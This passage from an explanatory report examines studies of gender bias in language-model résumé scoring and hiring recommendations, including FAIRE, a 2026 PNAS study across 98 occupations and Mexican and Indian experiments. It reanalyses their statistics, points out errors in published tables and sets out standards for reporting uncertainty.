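They also explain that such experiments usually understate discrimination, because a tool that deleted names and pronouns would show no gap but could still penalise women for other details. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the original applications with the obvious signs of gender removed, the differences between real women's and men's selection rates hardly changed. The experiment also does not identify the cause of the gap. The researchers suspect post-training but did not test this.

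### Testing applicant tracking systems

Employers often use an applicant tracking system to collect and rank applications, and its ratings can change whenever the vendor updates the software. Writing matched résumés by hand for every update would be slow. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) propose automating the work. Most of them work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup.

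In their method, a language model first writes résumés without personal details, including some that deliberately don't fit the job. The model then adds details such as gender, age or disability to each one, under instructions to keep the skills and experience the same. The method includes unqualified candidates because a biased system might overrate them as well as underrate qualified ones. The researchers advise that any language model used to score the résumés come from a different family than the one that wrote them, since a model may prefer its own style.

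Their demonstration compared a baseline with nine variants, using five jobs and 100 candidates. They ranked résumés by how similar the text was to the job description, rather than by asking a model for a rating. The variants raised the average score by 0.001 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but moved candidates by an average of four or five places out of 100.

No two of the paper's ten treatments differ in gender alone, so none of these figures measures a gender gap. The baseline candidate is a young man who lives near the job, speaks only French and has no disability, although the paper describes the starting résumés as neutral. The first variant is an older woman who lives far away and speaks English as well as French.

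The rankings have another problem, because the method ranks candidates only against others in the same variant. If the system added the same amount to every woman's score, the order within an all-female variant would stay the same, so the bias would show up only in the change in average score and not in the ranking measures.

The check on the rewritten résumés is also circular. The researchers compare similarity scores before and after the rewrite to see whether the model accidentally changed a candidate's qualifications, but a biased system would produce the same kind of difference. A program that replaced only the name and pronouns would leave the qualifications unchanged. The same pipeline could measure a gender gap if the researchers added a treatment identical to the baseline except for gender.

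## What does a difference from the baseline score show?

A difference from the baseline shows how much the score changed when the researcher added a signal, such as a name. To find out whether the candidate's gender mattered, the reader has to compare the difference for a man with the difference for a woman. Suppose a model gives an engineer's résumé 4.0 with no name, 4.3 with the name James and 4.3 with the name Emily. Both names raise the score by 0.3 points, so the gender gap is zero and Emily's increase doesn't show favouritism towards women.

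### The shared shift and the gender gap

With F, M and B again standing for the female, male and baseline scores, subtracting M − B from F − B leaves the gender gap. Averaging the two differences gives (F + M)/2 − B, which is how far the scores moved regardless of which gender the researcher added. If we call this the shared shift, each difference from baseline has two parts:

F − B = shared shift + half the gender gap

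M − B = shared shift − half the gender gap

In the example, the shared shift is +0.3 and the gap is 0. If James had scored 4.4 and Emily 4.2, both names would still have raised the score and the shared shift would still be +0.3, but the gap would be 0.2 points in James's favour.

A shared shift can have causes unrelated to gender. A résumé with a name may look more complete than one without. An extra line about volunteering may raise the rating, or lower it if the volunteering has little to do with the job. Chance can also produce a shared shift, because the baseline rating varies from run to run and is used to calculate both differences. If the baseline happens to be 0.1 points too low, both differences will be 0.1 points too high, so their agreement isn't independent evidence of a shift.

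A gap of −0.2 might mean that the model marks women down or that it marks men up, and a neutral baseline would distinguish the two. However, a résumé without a name may not be neutral. If the model treats an unnamed engineer as a man, the baseline is a second male score, and the whole gap will seem to come from marking women down. Armstrong and colleagues used two "anonymous" headings that produced different scores, which shows how hard it is to find a neutral version. A gender-neutral name is probably a better reference, since all three versions then have a name.

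### How FAIRE works

Wen and colleagues reported nearly all the scoring results of FAIRE, their April 2025 benchmark, as differences from a baseline. They used real résumés from a public dataset, covering ten categories: HR, IT, teaching, business development, healthcare, agriculture, sales, cooking, finance and engineering. They tested five models, since replaced by newer ones: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

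For direct scoring, each model received a job description and one résumé, and rated the résumé from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- relevance to the role
- significance of the experience
- relevance of the skills
- achievements
- cultural fit and personal traits

The prompt defined every score on every criterion and asked for only the numbers. Few résumés contain much evidence of cultural fit, so a model has more room to rely on assumptions about the candidate when scoring it. Racial differences were largest on the more subjective criteria, but the gender results are available only as averages over all five criteria.

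The models rated each original résumé for the baseline, then rated versions with a male or female signal. One set of versions added a name, and the other changed the description of the candidate's experience. The published examples of changed experience are all about race. In one, "supporting students in STEM fields" became "supporting Black students in STEM fields". This edit describes the students the applicant helped, so it is weak evidence of the applicant's own race. If the gender versions followed the same pattern, they were weak evidence of the applicant's gender.

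The average scores suggest how many résumés the researchers used. In eight of the ten occupations, the averages differ by multiples of 0.02, as they would if ten résumés were each rated on five criteria, giving fifty scores. The finance averages fit nine résumés and the engineering averages fit eight, which would make a total of 97 résumés and 485 scores per version. One extra point on one criterion for one résumé therefore raises an occupation's average by about 0.02.

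### GPT-4o's ratings with male and female names

The table gives GPT-4o's average scores from the name test. The last column, the gender gap, is missing from the paper.

| Occupation | Baseline | Male name | Female name | Male difference | Female difference | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR | 4.20 | 4.14 | 4.22 | −0.06 | +0.02 | +0.08 |
| IT | 4.12 | 4.26 | 4.18 | +0.14 | +0.06 | −0.08 |
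| Teaching | 4.26 | 4.34 | 4.38 | +0.08 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Business development | 4.04 | 4.20 | 4.16 | +0.16 | +0.12 | −0.04 |
| Healthcare | 4.04 | 4.26 | 4.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | −0.08 |
| Agriculture | 4.06 | 4.16 | 4.26 | +0.10 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Sales | 4.00 | 4.04 | 4.10 | +0.04 | +0.10 | +0.06 |
| Cooking | 4.12 | 4.16 | 4.16 | +0.04 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Finance | 4.29 | 4.24 | 4.24 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.00 |
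| Engineering | 4.15 | 4.30 | 4.35 | +0.15 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| **Average** | **4.13** | **4.21** | **4.22** | **+0.082** | **+0.095** | **+0.013** |

Male and female names both raised the scores in most occupations. Wen and colleagues tested each rise with a t-test across the ten occupations. The t-statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, and with ten occupations it is significant at the usual 5% level if it is above 2.26 or below −2.26. It was 2.63 for male names and 3.80 for female names, so both rises were significant.

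Almost all of the rise is shared shift, which averages about +0.09. In the racial part of the benchmark, names associated with each of five racial groups also raised the average score GPT-4o gave, by 0.04 to 0.11. Either the model rates résumés slightly higher when they have a name, or the baseline scores were a little low.

The gender gap is +0.013 points. Over all 485 scores, the female versions received six more rubric points in total than the male versions. The gap's standard error is 0.020, which gives a t-statistic of 0.64 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to +0.06. These results are compatible with no gap or a small gap in either direction, but not with an average gap of 0.15 points, about the size of the largest in the Texas teaching study.

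The gaps for individual occupations add little. Five favour women, three favour men and two are zero. The largest, +0.10 in agriculture, is only 1.4 standard deviations above the average of the ten, which is not unusual for the largest of ten numbers. In their discussion, Wen and colleagues contrast the +0.14 for male names in IT with the +0.02 for female names in HR. These two differences are measured from separate baselines, and the HR figure amounts to one rubric point in fifty.

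### Two significance tests do not make a third

Wen and colleagues tested the male and female scores against the baseline, but not against each other. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.028 for male names and 0.004 for female names. The lower p-value for female names does not show that GPT-4o rewards women more reliably. A direct test of the gap between male and female scores gives a p-value of 0.54.

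Statisticians have long warned about this mistake. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006) states the problem in its title. A blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), illustrates it with p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. Most researchers would treat the first as no evidence and the second as very strong evidence, yet the two results are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they came from separate experiments of equal precision, the difference between them would be 1.1 times its own standard error.

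The mistake can also hide a gap between male and female scores. Neither male nor female names moved Claude 3.5 Haiku's scores significantly from the baseline (p = 0.12 and 0.71). But the female versions scored higher than the male versions in eight of the ten occupations, mostly by a single rubric point. The average gap is tiny (+0.022), but it is consistent enough across occupations to be significant in a direct test (t = 2.70, p = 0.024).

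Direct tests are more sensitive because the male and female versions share the same résumés. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this kind of paired analysis for comparing two models on the same questions, and the formula works equally well for two genders on the same résumés:

Var(F − M) = Var(F) + Var(M) − 2 Cov(F, M)

The last term, the covariance, is large when résumés that score well under a male name also score well under a female name. Across ten occupations, GPT-4o's average scores for male and female names have a correlation of about 0.73. Treating the two sets of averages as unrelated would give a standard error of 0.039, nearly twice the paired figure of 0.020.

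### Errors in the published tables

Some of FAIRE's gender scores can't be right, and they appear not to have been corrected. An archived copy of the preprint's public record from July 2025 lists only the original version, which Wen and colleagues submitted on 2 April 2025.

The most serious error is that GPT-4o-mini's scores with male and female names are identical to GPT-4o's in all ten occupations, to two decimal places. Two models would not agree on twenty averages by chance. The scores probably belong to GPT-4o. The duplicated rows average 4.21 and 4.22, and with names associated with different races, GPT-4o averaged between 4.17 and 4.24, while GPT-4o-mini averaged between 4.40 and 4.42.

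The published t-statistics for GPT-4o-mini, −7.04 and −7.53, follow exactly from the duplicated scores, so the duplication is more than a typesetting mistake. The apparent finding that GPT-4o-mini marks down résumés with both male and female names comes from subtracting one model's baseline from another model's scores. The paper therefore contains no usable evidence about how GPT-4o-mini responds to these names.

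Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the wrong baseline in both gender tests. Its ten baseline scores there are identical to Claude 3.5 Haiku's, whereas its scores in the racial name test are lower. With those lower scores as the baseline, the difference for male names shrinks from −0.20 to −0.13, and the difference for female names shrinks from −0.14 to −0.07. The gender gap is +0.059 with either baseline, because the same baseline is subtracted from both the male and female scores.

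Sonnet's name scores may also be Haiku's, placed under the wrong heading along with Haiku's baseline. Nine of the twenty are identical to Haiku's scores in the experience test, and the other eleven are within 0.06 of them. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the résumés were the same.

Another duplication appears in GPT-4o's experience test, where the male scores for the first six occupations are the same as in the name test. The male average in this row is slightly above the baseline, but the published t-statistic of −2.50 requires an average below it. The researchers probably calculated the t-statistic from the correct scores and then printed the wrong ones. If so, the true male average was below the baseline and the female average was slightly above it, so the gap favoured women, but its size is unknown.

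Some smaller inconsistencies remain. The t-statistic of 2.63 for GPT-4o's male names matches a sales score of 4.00, not the printed 4.04. Using 4.00 would raise the average gap from +0.013 to +0.017, which is still far from significant. Llama's published t-statistics for the experience test don't follow from its printed scores. Llama's sales baseline is also 4.28 in the name test but 4.66 in the experience test, although both should be ratings of the same unaltered résumés.

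The ranking results also have problems. In the ranking test, the models saw one male and one female résumé together and ranked them first and second, and the researchers averaged the ranks over many repetitions. Without ties, the two average ranks must add up to 3, and for four of the models they do. GPT-4o's are 1.50 for men and 1.15 for women, which add up to 2.65. Taken literally, these averages mean that the model placed men first half the time and women first 85% of the time. Ties could produce such figures, but the answer format in the published prompt has one résumé for each rank.

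The other four models' ranks imply large preferences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed the man first in 89% of comparisons and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 63%, while GPT-4o-mini placed the woman first in 75% and Llama in 62%. However, Wen and colleagues deliberately made the two résumés from different originals so that the model would not see identical profiles. If the man's résumé was stronger in most of Sonnet's comparisons, ranking him first in those comparisons was correct. The design could still measure a gender gap if each original appeared equally often as male and as female, but the paper doesn't report whether the researchers balanced them this way.

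### Which conclusions survive

The next table shows the average gender gaps in direct scoring, calculated from the published scores. It leaves out GPT-4o-mini's name test and GPT-4o's experience test because of the duplicated rows.

| Signal | Model | Gender gap | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | GPT-4o | +0.013 | −0.03 to +0.06 | 0.54 |
| Name | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (doubtful) | +0.059 | +0.01 to +0.11 | 0.028 |
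| Name | Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.022 | +0.00 to +0.04 | 0.024 |
| Name | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.007 | −0.04 to +0.02 | 0.61 |
| Experience | GPT-4o-mini | +0.175 | +0.06 to +0.29 | 0.008 |
| Experience | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.090 | +0.02 to +0.16 | 0.021 |
| Experience | Claude 3.5 Haiku | +0.046 | −0.02 to +0.11 | 0.13 |
| Experience | Llama 3.3 70B | +0.124 | +0.01 to +0.24 | 0.042 |

Five of the eight p-values are below 0.05, but eight independent tests have about a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of producing at least one such result even if every true gap is zero. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.006 here. None of the gaps meets that threshold, since the smallest p-value, for GPT-4o-mini, is 0.008. All eight also fail the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false positives among the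 results a researcher declares significant.

These corrections apply to claims about particular models. Seven of the eight gaps are positive, so the results as a group still favour women. Five of the eight p-values are below 0.05, many more than chance alone would usually produce if the tests were independent. But the tests share the same résumés, so one unusual set of added lines could have affected several models at once.

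Wen and colleagues conclude that every model showed some bias and that its size and direction varied considerably. The direct scores don't support this for gender. The only gap that favours men is Llama's −0.007 with names, which is indistinguishable from zero. The direction clearly varies only in the rankings, and that variation may reflect differences between the résumés.

Their more cautious statements are better supported. They describe GPT-4o as balanced overall and Llama as not very sensitive to gendered names, and the small gaps in the name test are consistent with both descriptions. They also find that Claude 3.5 Haiku slightly favoured women, which is true of these résumés but has not passed a correction for multiple tests. Some models did rate women higher in fields such as agriculture and sales. But the gender tables contain 100 combinations of model, occupation and signal, each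 with about ten résumés, so some large gaps would appear by chance.

In the experience test, the male lines lowered GPT-4o-mini's scores by 0.42 points and the female lines by 0.24. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is susceptible to gender cues, but the average drop of 0.33 is shared shift and may have another cause. Extra text alone doesn't explain it, since the racial versions hardly changed this model's scores. The mention of gender may have lowered the scores, or the lines may have been less relevant to the jobs. A control line of similar length and content, with no mention of gender, would help to separate these explanations. The remaining gap of +0.175 is the largest in the table and the best candidate for a repeat test with more résumés.

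Wen and colleagues have made their code and data public, so other researchers could recover the missing scores and run the direct tests on individual résumés.

### What a sound report should include

FAIRE leaves out measures of uncertainty, which is common. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined 28 sets of published results on the fairness of hiring tools and found that 21 gave no measure of variability. The most useful addition would be the gender gap itself with a confidence interval. For paired comparisons, Miller suggests a table that includes the difference, its standard error, the confidence interval and the correlation between the two sets of scores, and also recommends stating the number of test items.

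NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on the items in a test from its performance on the wider population of similar items. The second is less certain, so it needs a wider interval. The six extra points GPT-4o gave the female versions of these 97 résumés are simply a count. An employer would want to know about other résumés, so the relevant result is the interval from −0.03 to +0.06. Executive Gov reports that, in a separate draft, NIST asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what a test was meant to measure.

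With few profiles, the usual formula can also give an interval that is too narrow. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and checked how often the standard 95% interval contained the true value. It did so 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. For a single proportion, such as the share of candidates a model would interview, the paper recommends the Wilson score interval or a simple Bayesian one. For averages over ten occupations, as in FAIRE, a common adjustment is to multiply the standard error by 2.26 instead of 1.96, as in the table above.

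As with the employers Kline and colleagues tested, results can vary widely around an average even when its interval is narrow. Wilson and colleagues found this when they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified Black and white men. For each ranking, they calculated the impact ratio, which is the lower group's selection rate divided by the higher group's. The average ratio was 0.763, with a 95% interval from 0.759 to 0.768. But individual ratios ranged from 0.04 to 1, and 55% fell below 0.8, a common threshold for possible discrimination. An audit of gender gaps by occupation should therefore show the separate results as well as the average.

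Testing more profiles does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from choosing one prompt or temperature, as *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out. The paper cites a study of text labelling in which 31% of the hypotheses tested with leading models led to wrong conclusions when the model or prompt varied. FAIRE used one scoring prompt, so its intervals don't include the uncertainty from the choice of prompt.

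Finally, a report should correct for the number of comparisons, and the correction is most convincing if the researchers choose the comparisons before they see the results. Vohra and Ravikiran chose their main test in advance and corrected 36 planned comparisons together, nine of them by gender. None was significant after the correction. One of the racial comparisons in hiring, a gap of +0.047 points with an interval from +0.002 to +0.092, would have been significant if tested alone. They reported that it missed the corrected threshold, did not claim that it was zero, and stated that they could reliably detect only differences of 0.064 points or more in their hiring ratings.

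They also used an equivalence test, a way to check whether a gap is small enough to ignore. Before collecting the data, researchers choose the smallest gap that would matter. After collecting it, they check whether the whole interval, usually a 90% one, lies within that limit. If an employer had decided beforehand that average gaps under 0.1 points were harmless, GPT-4o would have passed with names, since its 90% interval runs from −0.02 to +0.05. GPT-4o-mini would have failed in the experience test.

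A report of FAIRE's result for GPT-4o that meets these standards might read: "In early 2025, résumés with female names scored 0.013 points higher on a five-point scale than those with male names (95% interval −0.03 to +0.06). The test used 97 résumés in ten occupations and one prompt. The difference was not statistically significant before or after correction for eight tests."

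## Do the gaps follow the gender make-up of each occupation?

The gaps followed the gender make-up of occupations in the broadest experiment so far, a 2026 study led from Bocconi University. *Automating inequality?* had six language models score candidates in 98 occupations. The models scored women lower than men in occupations where very few workers are women, and higher in occupations where most are. Across all 98 occupations combined, the gap was close to zero. Large experiments on Mexican CVs and Indian job advertisements also found that the gap changes with the kind of job, although some of their results don't fit this pattern.

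### How opposite gaps cancel out

Suppose a model rates 100 mechanical engineers and 100 nurses out of 5, each once under a woman's name and once under a man's.

| Occupation | Women as % of workers | Average, female version | Average, male version | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical engineer | 10 | 3.9 | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Nurse | 90 | 4.1 | 4.0 | +0.1 |
| Both | | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Emily scores lower as an engineer than a man with the same profile, and David scores lower as a nurse than a woman with the same profile. An auditor who looked only at the bottom row would miss these gaps and conclude that gender makes no difference.

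The average also depends on the mix of jobs the auditor includes. With 300 nurses and 100 engineers, the same ratings give (300 × 0.1 − 100 × 0.1)/400 = +0.05, so the model appears to favour women slightly.

A straight line separates the two things that an average mixes together:

gap = a + b × (s − 0.5)

Here s is the share of women in the occupation, a is the gap in an evenly mixed occupation, and b is how steeply the gap rises with s. In the example, a is 0 and b is 0.25. If a were 0.15 with the same b, the gap would be +0.05 for engineers and +0.25 for nurses. The model would then favour women in both jobs, but the gaps would follow the make-up of the occupations just as closely as before. Researchers therefore have to estimate b to find out whether the gaps follow make-up, since b can be positive even if the gap never changes sign.

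### Ninety-eight occupations

*Automating inequality?* appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 16 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026). The models first wrote 35,280 résumés for jobs in the United States, 60 per model in each occupation, with the candidate's gender assigned at random in the prompt. They then scored the candidates and recommended salaries for them. In *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026), Antipov names the models as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok 4.1, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

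Female candidates scored about 2.7% lower than male candidates in occupations where women hold no more than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. On a rating of 4 out of 5, a 2.7% difference would be about 0.11 points, similar to the gaps that Gaebler and colleagues found for teachers in Texas. In a simulated first screening, the gap lowered women's chances of passing by 4.8 percentage points in the most male-dominated occupations.

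Carlos Carrasco Farré, who teaches AI at Toulouse Business School, told SMC España that this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other, but it can explain only part of the disagreement. A study of teachers and a study of many occupations could correctly report different gaps for the same model. However, several studies of the same occupation also disagree, and this can't explain why.

The two groups of occupations are extreme, and other researchers have tested few jobs that belong to either. In the United States, nurses are in the upper group, but elementary and middle school teachers and human resources workers, both just under 80% women, are slightly below it. Mechanical engineers are just outside the lower group, and software developers, at about 20% women, are well outside it. If the gap changes steadily between the extremes, it should be smaller than 2.7% for developers. If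 women average 5% of workers in the lower group and 90% in the upper one, a straight line between the two results gives about −1.7% for developers and +2.0% for human resources workers. These are rough estimates, and the true relationship may be curved.

Elass (2024), in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*, registered the project in May 2024, long before most of these models existed. The plan was to generate 45,000 CVs, telling the model that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender. The public part of the registration lists gender differences in the generated CVs and in screening rates as the main outcomes. It mentions that the experiment will cover various occupations but includes no prediction that the gap will reverse between them, and the detailed analysis plan is not public. The registration therefore gives more protection against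 selective reporting of the overall comparison than of the occupational pattern.

An earlier round of the same project gives the pattern some support. In a December 2024 seminar abstract with the same title, Elass, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) reported that leading models discriminated against women, most strongly in occupations that are male-dominated or highly unequal. The published study instead found an average gap near zero, but in both rounds women did worst in jobs held mostly by men.

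### Separating the writing from the rating

The models wrote the résumés as well as scoring them, so a woman could lose points because the model wrote her a weaker résumé than a man's or because it gave her a lower score for an identical one. A gender-swap experiment measures only the second kind of gap.

The two can be separated by changing the gender on a résumé after the model has written it. Take an engineer's résumé scored out of 100, with invented numbers:

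| Résumé written for | Gender stated at scoring | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A man | Man | 78 |
| A woman | Man | 77 |
| A woman | Woman | 76 |

The total difference is 76 − 78 = −2. The wording accounts for 77 − 78 = −1 of this (first two rows), and the stated gender accounts for the other 76 − 77 = −1 (last two rows).

Antipov reports that the models could score the same document differently when the stated gender changed from female to male, and that the wording they had chosen also affected the score. He gives no separate figure for each effect, so the 2.7% can't be read as the gap between identical résumés.

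In the résumés they wrote for women, the models more often stressed friendliness, helping colleagues and taking on extra duties, which rarely lead to promotion. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender, a separate program they trained identified the candidate's gender correctly 81% of the time. When the models were given details of a candidate's education and experience, the differences in wording shrank, but the bias in scoring remained. Real applicants supply such details, so the differences in wording may matter less outside the experiment.

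The writing effect may also depend on the language. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by several families of models and counted words linked to assertiveness and ambition, and words linked to warmth and cooperation. It found no broad difference between men's and women's résumés in either count. A trained program can combine many small clues that a word count may miss, so the two results may be compatible.

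### Recommended pay

Unlike the gender differences in scores, the differences in recommended pay did not average out to zero. When the prompt stated the candidate's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. In occupations where men's and women's real earnings differ most, the difference reached about $186.

These occupations have large pay gaps, but they are not necessarily the ones with the fewest women. A model could score a female nurse above a male nurse and still recommend lower pay for her. Gerszberg and colleagues found a similar split between hiring and pay in older models. Carrasco Farré points out that the difference in the newer study is far smaller than the real gender pay gap.

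The researchers also replaced the stated gender with a male or female name. In occupations with large pay gaps, five of the six models still recommended less for women, but GPT-5.4 recommended more. Testing a model with names can therefore lead to different conclusions than testing it with stated gender, as Tonneau and colleagues found for advice. A separate Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, described in Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), also found that salary advice to the same candidate differed by gender.

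### A general preference for women

In *Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation*, Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) tested an August 2024 version of GPT-4o on six jobs in Mexico. They built 2,350 CVs for each job, or 14,100 in all, by drawing at random from common Mexican names, large employers in Mexico and lists of suitable skills. About half the CVs had a female first name and stated that the candidate was a woman, and the rest had a male first name and stated that the candidate was a man. GPT-4o scored the CVs in groups of ten, on a scale of 1 to 10 with decimals allowed. The researchers then switched the name and stated gender on every CV, shuffled the CVs into new groups and had the model score them again.

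They report separate results for CVs that were originally female and those that were originally male, which the table combines into a single gap for each job. The intervals are approximate because they treat the two sets as independent and ignore any effect of scoring ten CVs together.

| Job | Gender gap (points) | 95% interval | Gap as % of male score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary school teacher | +0.27 | +0.23 to +0.31 | +3.9 |
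| Nurse | +0.25 | +0.21 to +0.30 | +3.8 |
| Cleaning supervisor | +0.14 | +0.10 to +0.19 | +2.1 |
| Chief financial officer | +0.09 | +0.05 to +0.13 | +1.4 |
| Software developer | +0.08 | +0.04 to +0.12 | +1.1 |
| Truck driver | −0.04 | −0.09 to +0.01 | −0.7 |

The gaps follow the stereotypes about these jobs. They are largest in teaching and nursing, small for financial officers and developers, and slightly negative for truck drivers. But there is also a general preference for women, which averages +0.13 points over the six jobs. Both a and b in the straight line are therefore positive. The result for developers conflicts most clearly with the PNAS pattern, which would suggest a small advantage for men in that job.

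Cruz and colleagues describe this result inconsistently. They say in their introduction that male candidates for truck driving and software development jobs tended to lose points when presented as women, but their results show that men's CVs gained points from the switch in both jobs.

Truck drivers' CVs gained points when relabelled in either direction: women's CVs gained 0.151 when relabelled as men's, and men's gained 0.066 when relabelled as women's. GPT-4o scored all the original CVs before any of the relabelled ones, so anything that raised scores in the second round would look like a benefit of switching. A rise of 0.11 points for everyone, combined with a gender gap of −0.04, would produce both figures: 0.11 + 0.04 = 0.15 for the women's CVs and 0.11 − 0.04 = 0.07 for the men's. FAIRE showed the same kind of shared shift. The cause of the shift for truck drivers is unclear, and the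 other five jobs show little sign of one.

Once the shift is removed, the interval for truck drivers includes zero. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that GPT-4o's preference for women was larger in some jobs than in others, but only weak evidence that it preferred men in any of them. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (2026) also found a general preference for women when 22 models chose between paired CVs in 70 professions.

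When the researchers retested some of the CVs and told the model to judge only job-relevant qualifications, gender still changed the scores in several jobs, though the effect was smaller in some. But six jobs are too few to estimate the slope precisely, and all the scores came from one model. Besides their share of women, the jobs differ in education, pay and status, any of which could explain part of the pattern.

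### Choosing from a job advertisement

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, covered a much wider range of jobs but gave the models no résumés. They took 332,044 advertisements posted on an Indian government job portal between July 2020 and November 2022. For each one, they asked a model which of two equally qualified candidates, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", should get an interview. They tested six small open-weight models released in 2024, each with seven to nine billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training).

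When a model has to choose between two equally qualified candidates, even a very slight preference can lead to the same choice every time. A model that would rate the man 4.01 and the woman 4.00, for example, might always pick the man. The percentages below are therefore not comparable in size with gaps in scores.

| Model | Women chosen (%) | Women chosen with the order of Mr. and Ms. reversed (%) |
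|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.3 | 99.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.2 | 99.5 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 61.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.0 | 41.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 19.6 |
| Ministral 8B | 1.4 | 99.9 |

In the original order, the models chose women between 1.4% and 87.3% of the time, but much of that spread comes from the order of the options. Ministral nearly always chose the candidate in the same position, regardless of gender, so it chose women about half the time across both orders. Three of the six models favoured women in the original order and four did in the reversed order, which doesn't match the statement in Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's abstract that most models tend to favour men.

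The occupational results are more informative, particularly for Llama 3.1, whose overall choices hardly changed with the order. It chose women for 31.2% of construction and extraction jobs, 31.3% of installation and repair jobs, 35.7% of production jobs and 49.8% of personal care and service jobs. The gap almost closed in the last group but did not reverse, as can happen when a model generally prefers men.

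The researchers measured how far each occupation is seen as men's or women's work by using the advertisements that asked for a man or a woman. Llama 3.1 chose women more often in the occupational groups where more employers asked for women, with a correlation of 0.84 across broad groups and 0.48 across detailed occupations. Fewer than 2% of advertisements contained such a request, and men and women were still sorted into different occupations when the researchers left those advertisements out, so the pattern doesn't arise only because the model obeyed the requests. The other models also showed positive correlations. This measure reflects what a small number of employers asked for, which may differ from the actual share of women in each occupation.

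To compare models with such different overall preferences, the researchers used the probability that each model gave to choosing the woman. They moved the cut-off for counting an advertisement as a choice of the woman until each model chose women for half the jobs. This removes the general preference and leaves only the differences between jobs. They then calculated a dissimilarity index, which compares how the jobs given to women and the jobs given to men are spread across occupations:

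D = ½ × Σ |women's share in the occupation − men's share in the occupation|

Each share is an occupation's percentage of all the jobs given to that gender. Suppose 60% of the jobs given to women are in nursing and 40% in engineering, and the figures for men are reversed. Then D is ½ × (20% + 20%) = 20%, so a fifth of the jobs given to women would have to move to the other occupation to match the men's distribution. In the experiment, D ranged from about 21% for Granite and Qwen to 38% for Gemma. The correlations suggest that the sorting mostly follows stereotypes, although D itself doesn't measure this.

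With the choices balanced in this way, five of the six models also picked women for lower-paid jobs. Advertised pay in the jobs given to women was about 9% lower for Granite and Llama 3.1, 13% lower for Qwen, 48% lower for Gemma and 57% lower for Ministral. For Llama 3, it was about 16% higher. Ministral's figure is doubtful because the model responded so strongly to order. Before the adjustment, the jobs it gave to women paid more than those it gave to men, and it tended to choose women only when an employer had asked for a woman.

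These differences concern which jobs the models gave to women, whereas the PNAS study measured how much the models would pay a woman in a given job. Before balancing, the jobs Llama 3.1 gave to women paid about 3% less than those it gave to men. The difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for occupation, location, date and job requirements, including whether the work was full-time.

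Llama 3.1 was more likely to choose the woman when the advertisement asked for skills in career counselling (by 7.6 percentage points), writing (5.6) or recruitment (4.1). It was 1.6 to 4.5 points less likely to do so for skills such as web development, computer hardware, accounting, or sales and management. It was also less likely to choose the woman when the job required cooking or hospitality skills, which doesn't match the usual stereotypes.

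### Human employers

Human recruiters show a similar pattern. Galos and Coppock (2023), in *Gender composition predicts gender bias*, reanalysed audit experiments from many countries that varied the gender of fictitious job applicants. Some of these experiments had found discrimination against women and others against men, and much of this difference was associated with the gender make-up of the occupation. Being a woman lowered an applicant's chances in male-dominated occupations, which tended to pay more, and raised them in female-dominated ones.

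Opposite gaps can cancel out among human employers too. *Gender discrimination in recruitment*, an audit by the French research institute IPP, found that employers contacted men and women equally often on average. IPP cites a review by Bertrand and Duflo (2017), which suggested that such results probably combine discrimination in both directions, and adds that women may face more discrimination when applying for senior management posts. However, Kline and colleagues, who tested only entry-level jobs, found that the gap depended on the company rather than the job title.

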